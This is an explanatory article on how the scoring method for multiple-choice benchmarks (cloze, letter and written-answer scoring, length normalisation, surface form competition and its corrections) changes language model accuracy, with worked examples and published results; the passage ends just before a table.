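# How answer format changes what multiple-choice benchmarks measure in language models

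## How does a language model get a score on a multiple-choice test?

Researchers use multiple-choice benchmarks to measure what a language model can do. Each benchmark is a fixed set of questions, and each question comes with a short list of possible answers, called options, one of which is correct. The model's score is its accuracy, the percentage of questions on which its choice matches the answer key. Software marks the answers, so the tests are cheap to run. Developers use the results to guide training and quote them when they release a model. Most of these benchmarks cover school and university subjects. A few cover knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a computer system, and those scores help people judge how dangerous a model is.

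A language model produces only text and probabilities for text, so whoever runs a multiple-choice test has to decide what counts as the model's choice. Answer-text scoring compares the probability the model assigns to the full text of each option. Letter scoring compares the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D. In written-answer scoring, the model writes a reply and the evaluator looks for the chosen option in it. The same model can get quite different scores under these three methods.

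### Tokens and the probability of an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it estimates the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. *Out of One, Many* (2022), a study that used the model GPT-3, gives the example of a model that reads "Can you come" and might give "home" a high probability and "bananas" a low one. After "Can you eat", it might do the reverse. To write text, software uses these probabilities to pick one token, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

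Most answers run to several tokens. The probability of a whole answer $a$, made of tokens $a_1, \dots, a_n$, after a question $q$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$P(a \mid q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

Each factor is the probability of one token given the question and the part of the answer that comes before it. Long products of small numbers are awkward to compute with, so evaluators take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

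$$\log P(a \mid q) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(a_i \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

Probabilities are never above 1, so their logarithms are never above zero, and the most probable answer is the one whose logarithms add up to the number closest to zero.

Software can compute the probability a model assigns to an answer without having the model write it. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) describe how their widely used public software, the LM Evaluation Harness, does this. The software joins the question and the answer into one text, runs the model over it once, and reads off the probability of each answer token given the text before it. This works even for answers the model would almost never produce.

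### The three procedures

In answer-text scoring, the prompt usually contains the question followed by the word "Answer:". The software appends the text of each option in turn and computes that text's log-probability. The option with the highest log-probability counts as the model's choice. When the prompt leaves out the list of options, researchers call this cloze scoring, after the fill-in-the-gap exercise. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) points out that the order of the options cannot matter in cloze scoring, because each option is scored without the others in the prompt. For the same reason, an option like "none of the above" makes no sense, as Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) note in *OLMES*, their proposal for a common evaluation standard. In a hybrid form, the prompt lists the options without letters, and the software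 still compares their full texts.

Raw probability favours short options, because every extra token multiplies the total by a number below one. The usual remedy is length normalisation, which divides the log-probability by the length of the answer:

$$\text{score}(a) = \frac{\log P(a \mid q)}{\text{length}(a)}$$

Length can be measured in tokens, characters or bytes. Dividing by tokens gives the average log-probability per token, but *Beyond Metrics* (2024) describes how two models can give every string the same probability and still get different normalised scores because they split text into tokens differently. Counting characters or bytes avoids this problem. No divisor suits every test. Gu and colleagues compared four rules on 15 models and found that dividing by characters was best for all 15 on HellaSwag, where the task is to continue a short description sensibly, but for none on OpenBookQA,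 a set of elementary science questions.

Letter scoring is much more like a human exam. Its best-known use is MMLU, a benchmark of 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020). Many are practice questions for real exams. The prompt names the subject, gives the question with its options lettered A to D, and ends with "Answer:". The model then produces probabilities for the next token, and the software takes the most probable of the four letters as the model's answer, even if some other word was more likely. This requires only one run of the model, where cloze scoring may need four, and it lets the model weigh the options against each other. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) argued for letters on both grounds.

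Written-answer scoring also puts the options in the prompt, but the model writes a reply. The software either takes the most probable token at every step (greedy decoding) or draws tokens at random according to their probabilities (sampling). The prompt may ask for step-by-step reasoning before the answer, known as chain of thought. The chosen option must then be extracted from the reply. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 text patterns, such as "Answer: C" and "correct answer is C", tried them in order and kept the first match. They also tried a second language model that other researchers had trained to extract answers. With pattern matching, a reply that fits none of the patterns earns no point, even if its answer is correct.

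### One question scored three ways

The table below shows invented numbers for an invented question, "Why does bread dough rise?", which has four options. Option C is correct. The middle columns come from a cloze prompt, and the last column comes from a prompt that lists the options with their letters.

| Option | Token probabilities | Product | Log-probability | Log-probability per token | Probability of the letter |
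|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. heat | 0.02 | 0.02 | −3.91 | −3.91 | 0.21 |
| B. water boils | 0.004 × 0.25 | 0.001 | −6.91 | −3.45 | 0.34 |
| C. yeast gives off gas | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6 | 0.003 | −5.81 | −1.45 | 0.31 |
| D. salt melts | 0.002 × 0.05 | 0.0001 | −9.21 | −4.61 | 0.06 |

Answer-text scoring without normalisation picks A, "heat", mostly because it is only one token long. Dividing by the number of tokens changes the choice to C. Letter scoring picks B by a margin of 0.03 and ignores the 0.08 of probability on tokens that aren't option letters. If the model is left to write and replies that yeast feeds on sugar in the dough and gives off carbon dioxide, "so the answer is C", written-answer scoring picks C.

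The same model therefore gets this question right or wrong depending on the scoring procedure. In the cloze format, "yeast" is five times as probable as "heat" as the first word of an answer, which suggests the model has some knowledge of the answer, yet "heat" has the highest raw product. The first words of the four options also have a combined probability of less than 13%. The rest went to other openings, some of which would have led to the right answer in different words.

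Accuracy leaves out the probabilities the model gives to the answers, because each question counts as 1 or 0. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) observe in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* that the probability of a correct answer can rise steadily through training, but the increase adds nothing to accuracy until that answer becomes more probable than the others.

### Guessing, worked examples and two kinds of model

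Blind guessing among four options is right 25% of the time, so the useful part of the MMLU scale starts at 25%. The three smaller GPT-3 models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested scored between 24.9% and 26.0%, which is indistinguishable from guessing. The largest scored 43.9%. If a model knew the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and guessed blindly at the others, its score would be $k + (1-k)/4$, so a score of 43.9% would mean a $k$ of about 25%. Solving for $k$ gives the standard correction for chance, (score − chance) / (1 − chance). This correction is rough because it ignores partial knowledge. A model that doesn't know any of the answers but can always rule out two wrong options and guess between the others will be right half the time.

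A guesser's score also varies more on small tests. Some MMLU subjects have only 100 questions. On a test that size, the standard deviation of a blind guesser's score is about 4 points around the expected 25%, so 30% in a single subject is very weak evidence that a model is doing better than guessing. Over the whole test of about 14,000 questions, the standard deviation is less than half a point.

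Many prompts include a few solved questions before the one being scored. Researchers call this few-shot prompting, and they call prompting without examples zero-shot. The practice spread with the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), and MMLU comes with five fixed examples per subject. The examples add text to the prompt but don't change the model. They mainly show the form of the task, which is a question, some options, then a single letter. That alone can raise a score by several points. The largest GPT-3 model scored about 37.7% on MMLU without examples and 43.9% with them. For Llama 3.1 8B, a much later open model from Meta, *Mind the Gap* (2025) measured 63.9% without examples, 65.8% with five, and 70.1% when the model reasoned in writing first.

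How much a model needs the examples depends on its training. A base model has only been trained to predict the next token of ordinary text, while an instruction-tuned model has had further training to follow instructions and answer questions. A base model given an exam question without examples may well continue with another question, because exam papers list one question after another. *Counting and Min-Cost Encoding for Tokenization in Large Language Models* (2026) scores base models by cloze, on the grounds that lettered prompts, unlike cloze prompts, typically need worked examples. However, *Global PIQA* (2025), a commonsense benchmark in more than 100 languages, warns that cloze can also be hard for base models without examples.

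Examples only partly fix letter scoring for small base models. Qian and colleagues compared test set-ups by whether scores rose steadily during training, were clearly above chance and ranked models consistently. On models with 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), cloze scoring won 76% of its pairwise comparisons and letter scoring won 20%. On three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the gap narrowed to 61% against 38%. They caution that three models are little evidence for a trend, but the direction fits the GPT-3 results on MMLU, where only the largest model scored clearly above chance.

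### Which procedure is common where

Letter scoring is the original method for MMLU and a standard one in public evaluation software, but not all MMLU scores are produced this way. The evaluation project behind *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) marks MMLU by checking whether the model's output exactly matches the right choice, which is a very short form of written-answer scoring. Biderman and colleagues cite a comparison of three MMLU implementations in which the scores differed widely and the ranking of the models changed.

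Answer-text scoring is now used mainly to test base models. For example, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) scores the Beam base model by likelihood on two commonsense tests, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. For MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, the model instead gets five worked examples and writes out its reasoning.

Current chat and reasoning models are usually scored on their written answers. One reason is that a model that reasons before it answers has no single next token at which to read off a letter. Another is that many companies offer their models only through an online interface, and *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) reports that some of these interfaces return probabilities for just a few of the most likely tokens, while others return none. A few top tokens may be enough to compare four letters, but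 answer-text scoring needs the probability of every token in every option, however unlikely.

A single comparison can mix two scoring methods. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a test of higher-level mathematics with three options per question, scored open models by log-likelihood and closed models by the answers they wrote. Some of the gap between the two groups could therefore come from the scoring method, and it's impossible to tell how much from the scores alone.

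### What a model knows and what a score shows

A model's score on a multiple-choice test depends on the test procedure as well as the model's knowledge. Knowledge here means the facts that training left in the model and that some reasonable way of asking brings out, even if other ways fail. Hendrycks and colleagues designed MMLU to measure knowledge from pretraining, the stage that produces a base model. But the test measures accuracy under one procedure, which can differ greatly from the model's knowledge.

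Biderman and colleagues tested several base models on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult grade-school science questions, using both cloze and letter scoring and no worked examples. Falcon-7B scored 40.2% by cloze and 25.9% by letter. The cloze score shows that the model knows some science, which the letter score alone would not show. Mistral-7B scored higher by letter, at 72.4%, than by cloze, at 50.1%. The margins of error were under 3 points, too small to explain either gap, so neither method gives lower scores for every model.

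The scoring method also affects comparisons between models. Gu and colleagues collected published ARC-Challenge scores and found that Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B were almost level on a public leaderboard that used cloze scoring, at 59.4% and 60.2%. In Meta's own figures, which used answer letters, the two models scored 67.6% and 78.6%.

A multiple-choice score can overstate or understate what a model knows. It can be too high because a lucky guess earns the same point as a known answer, and because the options sometimes give the answer away. It can be too low because of problems with the option letters, with extracting the answer from the model's output, or with surface form competition, in which several wordings of the right answer split its probability and a wrong option wins.

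## How can probability spread over synonyms make a known answer lose?

A language model divides a fixed amount of probability among all the strings it could write next, and many of those strings mean the same thing. "Bath", "bathtub" and "a bathtub" are three strings for one object, and probability given to one is unavailable to the other two. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this effect in *Surface Form Competition* and argued that it made the language models of the time look worse at multiple-choice questions than they were. A surface form is a particular string of text, as opposed to the idea it expresses, so even changing the capitalization produces a different surface form.

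The effect matters most in cloze scoring. Holtzman and colleagues take their main example from CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday life. The question is what someone who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the options are "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle". A person reading the list can see that only the whirlpool bath makes sense. But a model given only the question is much more likely to write "bathtub" than "whirlpool bath", and "bathtub" is a good answer that isn't on the list.

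In their other example, the question is which nation in North America is the most populous. Given the options "USA" and "Canada", GPT-3 assigns the higher probability to "USA". When "USA" is replaced with "U.S. of A.", it assigns the higher probability to "Canada". The first result shows that the model has learned the fact, so the error in the second comes from the odd wording alone.

### A known answer that loses

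Suppose that after the bath question a model assigns 0.30 to "bathtub", 0.20 to "bath", 0.02 to "whirlpool bath" and 0.05 to "puddle". The three wordings of the right idea total 0.52, more than ten times the probability of "puddle". Of the three, however, only "whirlpool bath" is an option, so answer-text scoring compares 0.02 with 0.05 and selects "puddle".

Splitting does no harm if every option holds the same fraction of its idea's total probability, because the options then rank in the same order as the ideas. In this example, "whirlpool bath" holds only one twenty-sixth of its idea's total of 0.52 and would have needed about a tenth to win, while "puddle" has few competing wordings. Raw scoring therefore favours options that are hard to say in another way.

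Length normalisation happens to pick the right answer to this question, but only because that answer is longer. If "whirlpool bath" is two tokens and "puddle" is one, their log-probabilities per token are −1.96 and −3.00, so "whirlpool bath" wins. With a probability of 0.005, "coffee cup" would also beat "puddle", at −2.65, because it is two tokens long.

The ideal fix would be to add up all the wordings of each option and compare the totals. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, write this as

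$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{z \in G_a} P(z \mid q)$$

where $G_a$ is the set of all strings that mean the same as option $a$, including $a$ itself. The formula is easy to state and nearly impossible to use, because nobody can list every string in $G_a$, and many strings are only partial synonyms. Any practical method has to get at the total indirectly.

### Dividing out the wording

Holtzman and colleagues propose to score each option by how much the question raises its probability. "Whirlpool bath" is an unlikely thing to write in almost any setting, so a probability of 0.02 is a big jump. The method computes the probability of the option twice, once after the question and once after a neutral stub that carries no information about the question, and divides the first by the second:

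$$\text{score}(a) = \frac{P(a \mid q)}{P(a \mid d)}$$

Here $d$ is the stub, which for CommonsenseQA is "? the answer is:". Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction, so the method needs two log-probabilities per option and no change to the model.

The score has a long name, domain conditional pointwise mutual information. Pointwise mutual information is a standard measure of how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance. For a question $q$ and an answer $a$ it is

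$$\text{PMI}(q, a) = \log \frac{P(a \mid q)}{P(a)}$$

The probability of seeing both $q$ and $a$ can be written in two ways, as $P(a \mid q)\,P(q)$ or as $P(q \mid a)\,P(a)$. Setting the two equal and dividing both sides by $P(a)\,P(q)$ gives

$$\frac{P(a \mid q)}{P(a)} = \frac{P(q \mid a)}{P(q)}$$

$P(q)$ is the same for every option, so it cannot affect the ranking. Choosing the option with the highest mutual information is therefore the same as choosing the one with the highest $P(q \mid a)$, which is the option that makes the question most probable. Because every option is scored by the probability of the same string, the question, an option no longer loses probability to its synonyms.

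The words "domain conditional" refer to the stub, which is usually the last few words of the prompt, such as "because" when the task is to pick the cause of an event. In principle the divisor should be $P(a)$, the probability of the answer with nothing before it, but Holtzman and colleagues found that estimates of this number varied wildly. GPT-2 and GPT-3 were not trained to score excerpts without context, and many of the answers were very rare on the web. A stub at least indicates what sort of text comes next. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* had already divided by the answer's probability after "Answer: " or "A: ", but only on three groups of questions where this helped on development data.

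The table below continues the invented example, with made-up probabilities for the stub.

| String | Probability after the question | Probability after the stub | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| whirlpool bath | 0.02 | 0.00001 | 2,000 |
| bathtub | 0.30 | 0.00015 | 2,000 |
| bath | 0.20 | 0.0001 | 2,000 |
| puddle | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 500 |

The question makes each wording of the right idea 2,000 times more probable but "puddle" only 500 times more probable, so "whirlpool bath" now wins. The three wordings also get equal scores, as they should if the score measures only the idea.

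They tie because of how the numbers were chosen. Let $s_q$ be the fraction of the idea's probability that falls on the listed wording after the question, and $s_d$ the same fraction after the stub. Then

$$\frac{P(a \mid q)}{P(a \mid d)} = \frac{P(G_a \mid q)}{P(G_a \mid d)} \times \frac{s_q}{s_d}$$

where $P(G_a \mid q)$ is the total over all the wordings. In the table "whirlpool bath" has one twenty-sixth of the total in both columns, so $s_q / s_d$ is 1 and the wording drops out. In a real model the two fractions can differ. A question that mentions a hotel spa would presumably raise the share of "whirlpool bath" against "bathtub".

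Even when the fractions match, the result is the ideal total divided by the idea's probability after the stub, rather than the total itself. Wiegreffe and colleagues object that this lowers the score of any answer that fits many questions, and that there is no reason in advance why the correction should pick the option with the highest ideal total. In the invented example, if "puddle" had a stub probability of 0.00001 instead of 0.0001, its ratio would be 5,000 and it would win again, even though its probability after the question would still be 0.05.

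Whether this marking down is a fault depends on the test. *Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification* (2021) describes an older method that multiplies $P(q \mid a)$ by $P(a)$. By the identity above, that product ranks the options exactly as the raw probability $P(a \mid q)$ does. The correction therefore ignores $P(a)$, which is how common each answer is in general. This is sensible if common and uncommon strings are equally likely to be the right option, but it discards useful evidence if the right options tend to be common strings.

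### What the correction did for GPT-2 and GPT-3

Holtzman and colleagues tested the correction on four sizes of GPT-2, from 125 million to 1.6 billion parameters, and four sizes of GPT-3, from 2.7 billion to 175 billion. These were the standard base models of 2021, and far stronger ones have since replaced them. The tests covered 16 splits of 13 datasets, where a split is a separately scored part, such as the easy or hard half of ARC. The tasks included continuing a story, answering a science question, and choosing a fixed label, such as "positive" or "negative" for a sentence from a film review. The main experiments used no worked examples.

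By their count, the corrected score was best or tied for best on 62.5% to 87% of the splits, depending on model size. The lowest figure, for the largest model, was still more than 40 percentage points above that of the next method, length normalisation.

The table gives the percentage accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model on five splits. The "stub only" column gives the accuracy from picking the option that is most probable after the stub, without using the question.

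| Split | Raw | Length-normalised | Corrected | Stub only | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 | 10.6 | 25 |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 | 16.3 | 20 |
| ARC-Challenge | 40.2 | 43.2 | 45.5 | 22.6 | about 25 |
| ARC-Easy | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 | 36.2 | about 25 |
| HellaSwag | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 | 43.5 | 25 |

On OpenBookQA, the model scores 8 points above guessing with raw scoring and 33 points above guessing with the correction. Anyone who saw only the raw score would badly underestimate how much elementary science the model could recall. On CommonsenseQA, the correction raises the raw score by 5.7 points, while length normalisation lowers it by 3.6.

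The correction does worse than raw scoring on ARC-Easy, by 10.2 points, and on HellaSwag, by 4.1 points. On HellaSwag it is also 23.7 points below length normalisation. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that it fails on ARC-Easy because the dataset consists of questions that a simple search or word-matching program could solve, and many of the right answers are stock phrases, which are probable even without the question. In HellaSwag, they suggest, an earlier model wrote the wrong endings and many of them are odd in any context, so a method that discounts how natural an ending sounds discards the most useful evidence.

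The stub-only column supports both explanations. Picking the most natural ending without reading the description is right 43.5% of the time on HellaSwag and 36.2% on ARC-Easy, compared with 25% by chance. On both benchmarks, the more common string is more likely to be correct, and dividing by how common it is lowers accuracy.

The same column shows that picking the most ordinary string on OpenBookQA is right only 10.6% of the time, less than half the rate of blind guessing, so the right option tends to be an unusual string. Any rule that marks down ordinary strings would gain on such a test, even if synonyms had taken no probability from the right answer. Part of the 24.8-point gain over raw scoring may therefore come from how the question writers chose their wrong options. We can't tell from the gain alone how much comes from that and how much from competition between synonyms, because unusual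 wording also makes a right answer lose to its synonyms.

Some of the gains on fixed labels have even less to do with synonyms. On the film reviews, the correction raised the accuracy of the GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters from 54.5% to 80.0%. Every review has the same two options, so the correction multiplies the score of "positive" by one constant and the score of "negative" by another. This only moves the point at which the choice switches from one label to the other. A gain of 25 points therefore means that the model chose one label far too often under raw scoring. Holtzman and colleagues note that their method also removes this kind of bias towards common words.

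Tamborrino, Pellicanò and colleagues (2020) had already found the same pattern across datasets with another model in *Pre-training Is (Almost) All You Need*. They scored the question instead of the answer, using RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in hidden words. They hid the question's words one at a time and measured how well the model recovered them when a given answer was present. On CommonsenseQA this reached 47.8%, against 37.4% when they hid the answer's words instead. On HellaSwag, hiding the question's words did worse, at 37.1% against 58.8%. They tried the method because answers differ in word frequency, punctuation and length, and did not mention synonyms.

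Gu and colleagues later compared normalisation rules and found that the mutual-information correction was best for every model on OpenBookQA and for none on ARC-Easy or HellaSwag, so whether it helps depends largely on the dataset. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) found the same order of the three methods on ARC-Easy. The billion-parameter model they trained scored 71.6% with raw scoring, 65.7% with normalisation by tokens and 61.2% with the correction.

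### Taking the competition away

A gain in accuracy shows that the correction fixes some problem. To show that the problem is surface form competition, Holtzman and colleagues ran an experiment that removes the competition without changing the scoring rule. They used COPA, a dataset in which each question describes an event and offers two possible causes or two possible effects.

In one example, a model must choose why a bar closed: it was crowded, or it was 3 AM. The ordinary prompt is "The bar closed because", and the software compares the probabilities of the two causes. GPT-3 gave "it was crowded" the higher probability, which is wrong, since bars usually close at a set hour. The flipped version puts each cause first and replaces "because" with "so". The software then compares the probability of "the bar closed" after "It was 3 AM so" and after "It was crowded so". GPT-3 gave it a higher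 probability after "It was 3 AM so", which is the correct cause.

In this example, flipping the prompt removed the penalty for unusual wording. In the ordinary prompt, "it was 3 AM" had a log-probability of about −16. Changing the time to 3:30 lowered it to about −20, a factor of about 55 in natural logarithms, although the two answers are equally good. In the flipped prompt, "the bar closed" had a log-probability of about −12 after either time.

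Flipping every question in COPA produced a dataset called COPA Flipped. If competition had been lowering the raw scores, they should rise on the flipped version. The table gives accuracy in per cent for four GPT-2 models, followed by four GPT-3 models.

| Parameters | Raw, COPA | Raw, COPA Flipped | Change | Corrected, COPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 61.0 | 63.2 | +2.2 | 62.8 |
| 350 million | 67.0 | 66.4 | −0.6 | 70.0 |
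| 760 million | 69.8 | 70.8 | +1.0 | 69.4 |
| 1.6 billion | 69.0 | 73.0 | +4.0 | 71.6 |
| 2.7 billion | 68.4 | 68.4 | 0.0 | 74.4 |
| 6.7 billion | 75.8 | 76.8 | +1.0 | 77.0 |
| 13 billion | 79.2 | 79.0 | −0.2 | 84.2 |
| 175 billion | 85.2 | 83.6 | −1.6 | 89.2 |

Holtzman and colleagues say that raw scoring does better on COPA Flipped, and they conclude that surface form competition is the main reason raw and length-normalised scores fall short of corrected ones. Their results support these claims much more weakly than that wording suggests. Raw accuracy rose for four models, stayed the same for one and fell for three, including the two largest. The average gain was 0.7 points, compared with 2.9 points from the correction on the original questions. The scores move in steps of 0.2 points, which fits a test of 500 questions, and the sampling error of a single score on a test that size is about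 2 points. Only the gain at 1.6 billion parameters is clearly larger than that.

They also point out that raw, length-normalised and corrected scoring give identical results on COPA Flipped. This must happen whatever caused the original gap, because the same string follows every option, so dividing by its length or its stub probability changes both scores equally. The informative comparison is between the flipped scores and the corrected scores on the original questions, which should match if the correction only removes competition. For the three largest gaps, at 2.7, 13 and 175 billion parameters, the flipped scores are 5 to 6 points lower than the corrected ones. On average, the flipped scores are closer to the raw scores than to the corrected ones.

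A reasonable defence of the original claim is that flipping a sentence can make it clumsy, because "so" and "because" are not exact opposites and a pronoun may now come before the name it stands for. Holtzman and colleagues think this is the likely reason the corrected scores are lower on COPA Flipped. The clumsiness would lower raw scores too, which could hide a real benefit from removing the competition. But then the experiment can't show how large that benefit is, and it gives little support to the claim that competition is the primary cause. COPA is also a single dataset with two options per question, and its raw scores were not very far below the corrected ones to begin with. The gap was much larger on OpenBookQA, which the experiment did not include.

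The examples show that the mechanism is real. "U.S. of A." lost to "Canada" but "USA" did not, and half an hour's difference in closing time changed a probability by a factor of about 55. The 2021 experiments don't show how many questions models got wrong for this reason. Wiegreffe and colleagues observed that better accuracy can have several causes and that nobody had measured the competition directly, so they worked out an upper limit on its effect. Later researchers have also tried scoring several wordings of each option. When Janeiro and colleagues did this on ARC-Easy and kept the most probable wording of each option, their billion-parameter English model's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 70.5%, because the wrong options gained more from rewording than the right ones did.

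The correction is still used for base models. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) applies it to ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, and divides by length in characters on most of its other tests. The correction helps much less once the options are in the prompt. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that it always raised accuracy when the prompt left out the options. When the prompt included them, it generally lowered accuracy for the two strongest models tested, both of which did best with the options included.

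## How much accuracy can synonyms cost, and when can they cost nothing?

Wiegreffe and colleagues set an upper limit on the effect of synonyms, which can be calculated from the probabilities of the listed options alone. For some prompts, this limit is almost zero.

### A ceiling on the competition

Their account starts from the sets in the ideal fix described above, where $G_a$ holds every string that means the same as option $a$. Surface form competition (SFC) is the probability inside those sets that does not fall on the listed wordings:

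$$\text{SFC} = \sum_{a} \big( P(G_a \mid q) - P(a \mid q) \big)$$

Here $q$ is the whole prompt, with or without the options. In the invented bath example, "bathtub" and "bath" have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.20. If no other option has synonyms worth counting, the competition is 0.50.

Like the ideal prediction, this sum is out of reach for a real test. Software can approximate the sets by sampling many answers and grouping them by meaning, but Wiegreffe and colleagues consider the result noisy. The total probability of the options as worded is easy to compute, however. They call it the probability mass on answer choices, or PMA:

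$$\text{PMA} = \sum_{a} P(a \mid q)$$

If the options differ in meaning, no string belongs to two sets, so the totals of all the sets add up to at most 1. PMA is the part of that sum that falls on the listed wordings. Subtracting it gives

$$0 \le \text{SFC} \le 1 - \text{PMA}$$

In the bath example, suppose "coffee cup" and "cup" have a combined probability of 0.01. PMA is then 0.08 and the ceiling is 0.92, far above the actual competition of 0.50. The other 0.42 is the probability of strings that are not synonyms of any option, such as "a swimming pool" or the start of an unrelated sentence. The ceiling is therefore loose whenever the model gives such strings a lot of probability.

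PMA can't exceed 1 as long as no option is the beginning of another. The probability of "2" includes every text that starts with that token, so if "2" and "200" are both options and share their first token, the probability of "200" is counted twice. To prove the bound, we can extend every option in all possible ways until the strings have the same length. Each option's probability equals the total of its extensions, and no extension belongs to two options. Since the probabilities of all strings of that length add up to 1, the options' total can't be higher. At most 24 of the 1,140 MMLU questions in the study broke the condition, along with 5 of 500 from CommonsenseQA and none from OpenBookQA. Synonyms can break it too, because "bath" may be the first token of "bathtub".

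### When the choice cannot change

Synonyms could overturn the model's choice, $a_1$, only if they lifted another option above it, and the runner-up, $a_2$, has the shortest way to go. In the worst case, all the probability outside the options belongs to synonyms of the runner-up. If even that amount is smaller than the gap, synonyms cannot have affected the choice:

$$1 - \text{PMA} < P(a_1 \mid q) - P(a_2 \mid q)$$

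In a two-option example from Wiegreffe and colleagues, a model assigns a probability of 0.55 to "whirlpool bath" and 0.35 to "puddle", which leaves 0.10 for everything else. Even if all of that went to synonyms of "puddle", its total would be 0.45, still below 0.55.

If "whirlpool bath" had a probability of 0.40 instead, its lead over "puddle" would shrink to 0.05 and the leftover probability would grow to 0.25, so counting synonyms could put "puddle" ahead. This would happen if synonyms of "puddle" held 0.10 and synonyms of "whirlpool bath" held 0.02, for totals of 0.45 and 0.42. It would not happen if the leftover were split evenly between the two, or if more than 0.20 of it lay on strings unrelated to either.

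The runner-up's probability appears on both sides of the condition and cancels. If $r$ is the total on the third and lower options, what remains is

$$P(a_1 \mid q) > \frac{1 - r}{2}$$

With two options, the leading option needs more than half of all the probability to pass the test. Cloze prompts rarely pass because a model that hasn't seen the options seldom gives any of them close to half of its probability, however well it knows the answer.

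Counting synonyms can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. For example, if "whirlpool bath" leads and is correct, counting the synonyms of "puddle" could put "puddle" ahead. The share of questions that fail the condition is therefore an upper limit on the share of choices that would change. The accuracy lost to synonyms is at most the share of questions that fail the condition and that the model also got wrong.

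### Six models and three kinds of prompt

Wiegreffe and colleagues measured PMA on six models released between 2020 and 2022, all long superseded. Three were base models: OPT 30B and two sizes of GPT-3, curie (about 6.7 billion parameters) and davinci (about 175 billion). The other three were further trained to follow instructions: davinci-instruct-beta (the same size as davinci), FLAN-T5 XXL (about 11 billion), and text-davinci-003 (whose size OpenAI did not publish).

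The questions were the 500 in OpenBookQA's test set, 500 from CommonsenseQA and the first 20 from each MMLU subject. One OpenBookQA item is the unfinished sentence "kinetics change stored energy into motion and", with the options "snacks", "naps", "kites" and "warmth". The first prompt format contained only the unfinished sentence, the second added the options as a plain list, and the third labelled the options with letters. The full text of each option was scored in the first two formats, and the letters were scored in the third. Each prompt came with 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 worked examples in the same format.

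The table gives results for MMLU with two worked examples. "Cleared" is the percentage of questions that meet the condition above, so synonyms cannot have changed the model's choice on them.

| Model | PMA, hidden (%) | PMA, listed (%) | PMA, lettered (%) | Cleared, hidden | Cleared, listed | Cleared, lettered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 3.4 | 73.7 | 98.5 | 0.6 | 40.5 | 78.3 |
| GPT-3 curie | 3.6 | 65.1 | 98.9 | 1.2 | 30.1 | 86.1 |
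| GPT-3 davinci | 5.8 | 83.5 | 99.2 | 2.5 | 59.1 | 94.2 |
| davinci-instruct-beta | 5.1 | 86.4 | 98.5 | 2.1 | 68.9 | 95.9 |
| FLAN-T5 XXL | 4.2 | 93.4 | 99.4 | 1.8 | 89.7 | 98.7 |
| text-davinci-003 | 8.4 | 96.6 | 99.9 | 7.1 | 96.0 | 99.9 |

Every model puts nearly all of its probability on the letters when the options are lettered. For the three instruction-tuned models, synonyms could have changed at most about 4% of the choices on MMLU, and fewer on the other two datasets. So if such a model scores 60% on a lettered test with a couple of examples, competition between synonyms can't explain why it didn't score 80%.

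The condition clears fewer questions for the base models, but synonyms are probably not the reason. On CommonsenseQA with letters and two examples, OPT 30B has a PMA of 97.7%, yet the condition clears only 63.4% of the questions. The model is right 21.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing among five options. A model that is close to guessing may spread its probability almost evenly over the letters, so even the remaining 2% can exceed the gap between the top two.

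Instruction-tuned models also need fewer examples to reach this point. On lettered MMLU questions with no examples, FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003 had PMAs above 99%, while curie had a PMA of 69.6% and none of its choices met the condition. With one example, curie's PMA rose to 98.5% and 79% of its choices met the condition.

When the prompt hides the options, few questions meet the condition. The highest share for any model and dataset is 19.6%, for text-davinci-003 on CommonsenseQA. Worked examples help only a little, and even with eight of them, PMA on OpenBookQA was below 4% for every model. Synonyms may still not have changed the models' choices on the remaining questions, because with a PMA of 4%, the amount of competition could be anywhere from 0 to 96%.

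A further experiment separated the effect of the question from that of the options. Without worked examples, adding the MMLU options to an otherwise empty prompt raised average PMA from 0 to about 67% and accuracy by about 6 points. Adding the question then raised PMA by only about 3 points but accuracy by about 12. The options specify which strings count as answers, while the question shifts probability among them. Synonym competition is therefore mainly a problem when answer text is scored without showing the options, and letter scoring largely avoids it.

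### More probability on the options, fewer right answers

As PMA rose, accuracy rose for some models and fell for others. If lost probability were the main cause of low scores, accuracy should have risen for all of them. The next table shows percentage accuracy with two worked examples. Its last three columns give the rank correlation between PMA and accuracy across prompt formats and numbers of examples, where 1 means the two always rise together and −1 means one always falls as the other rises.

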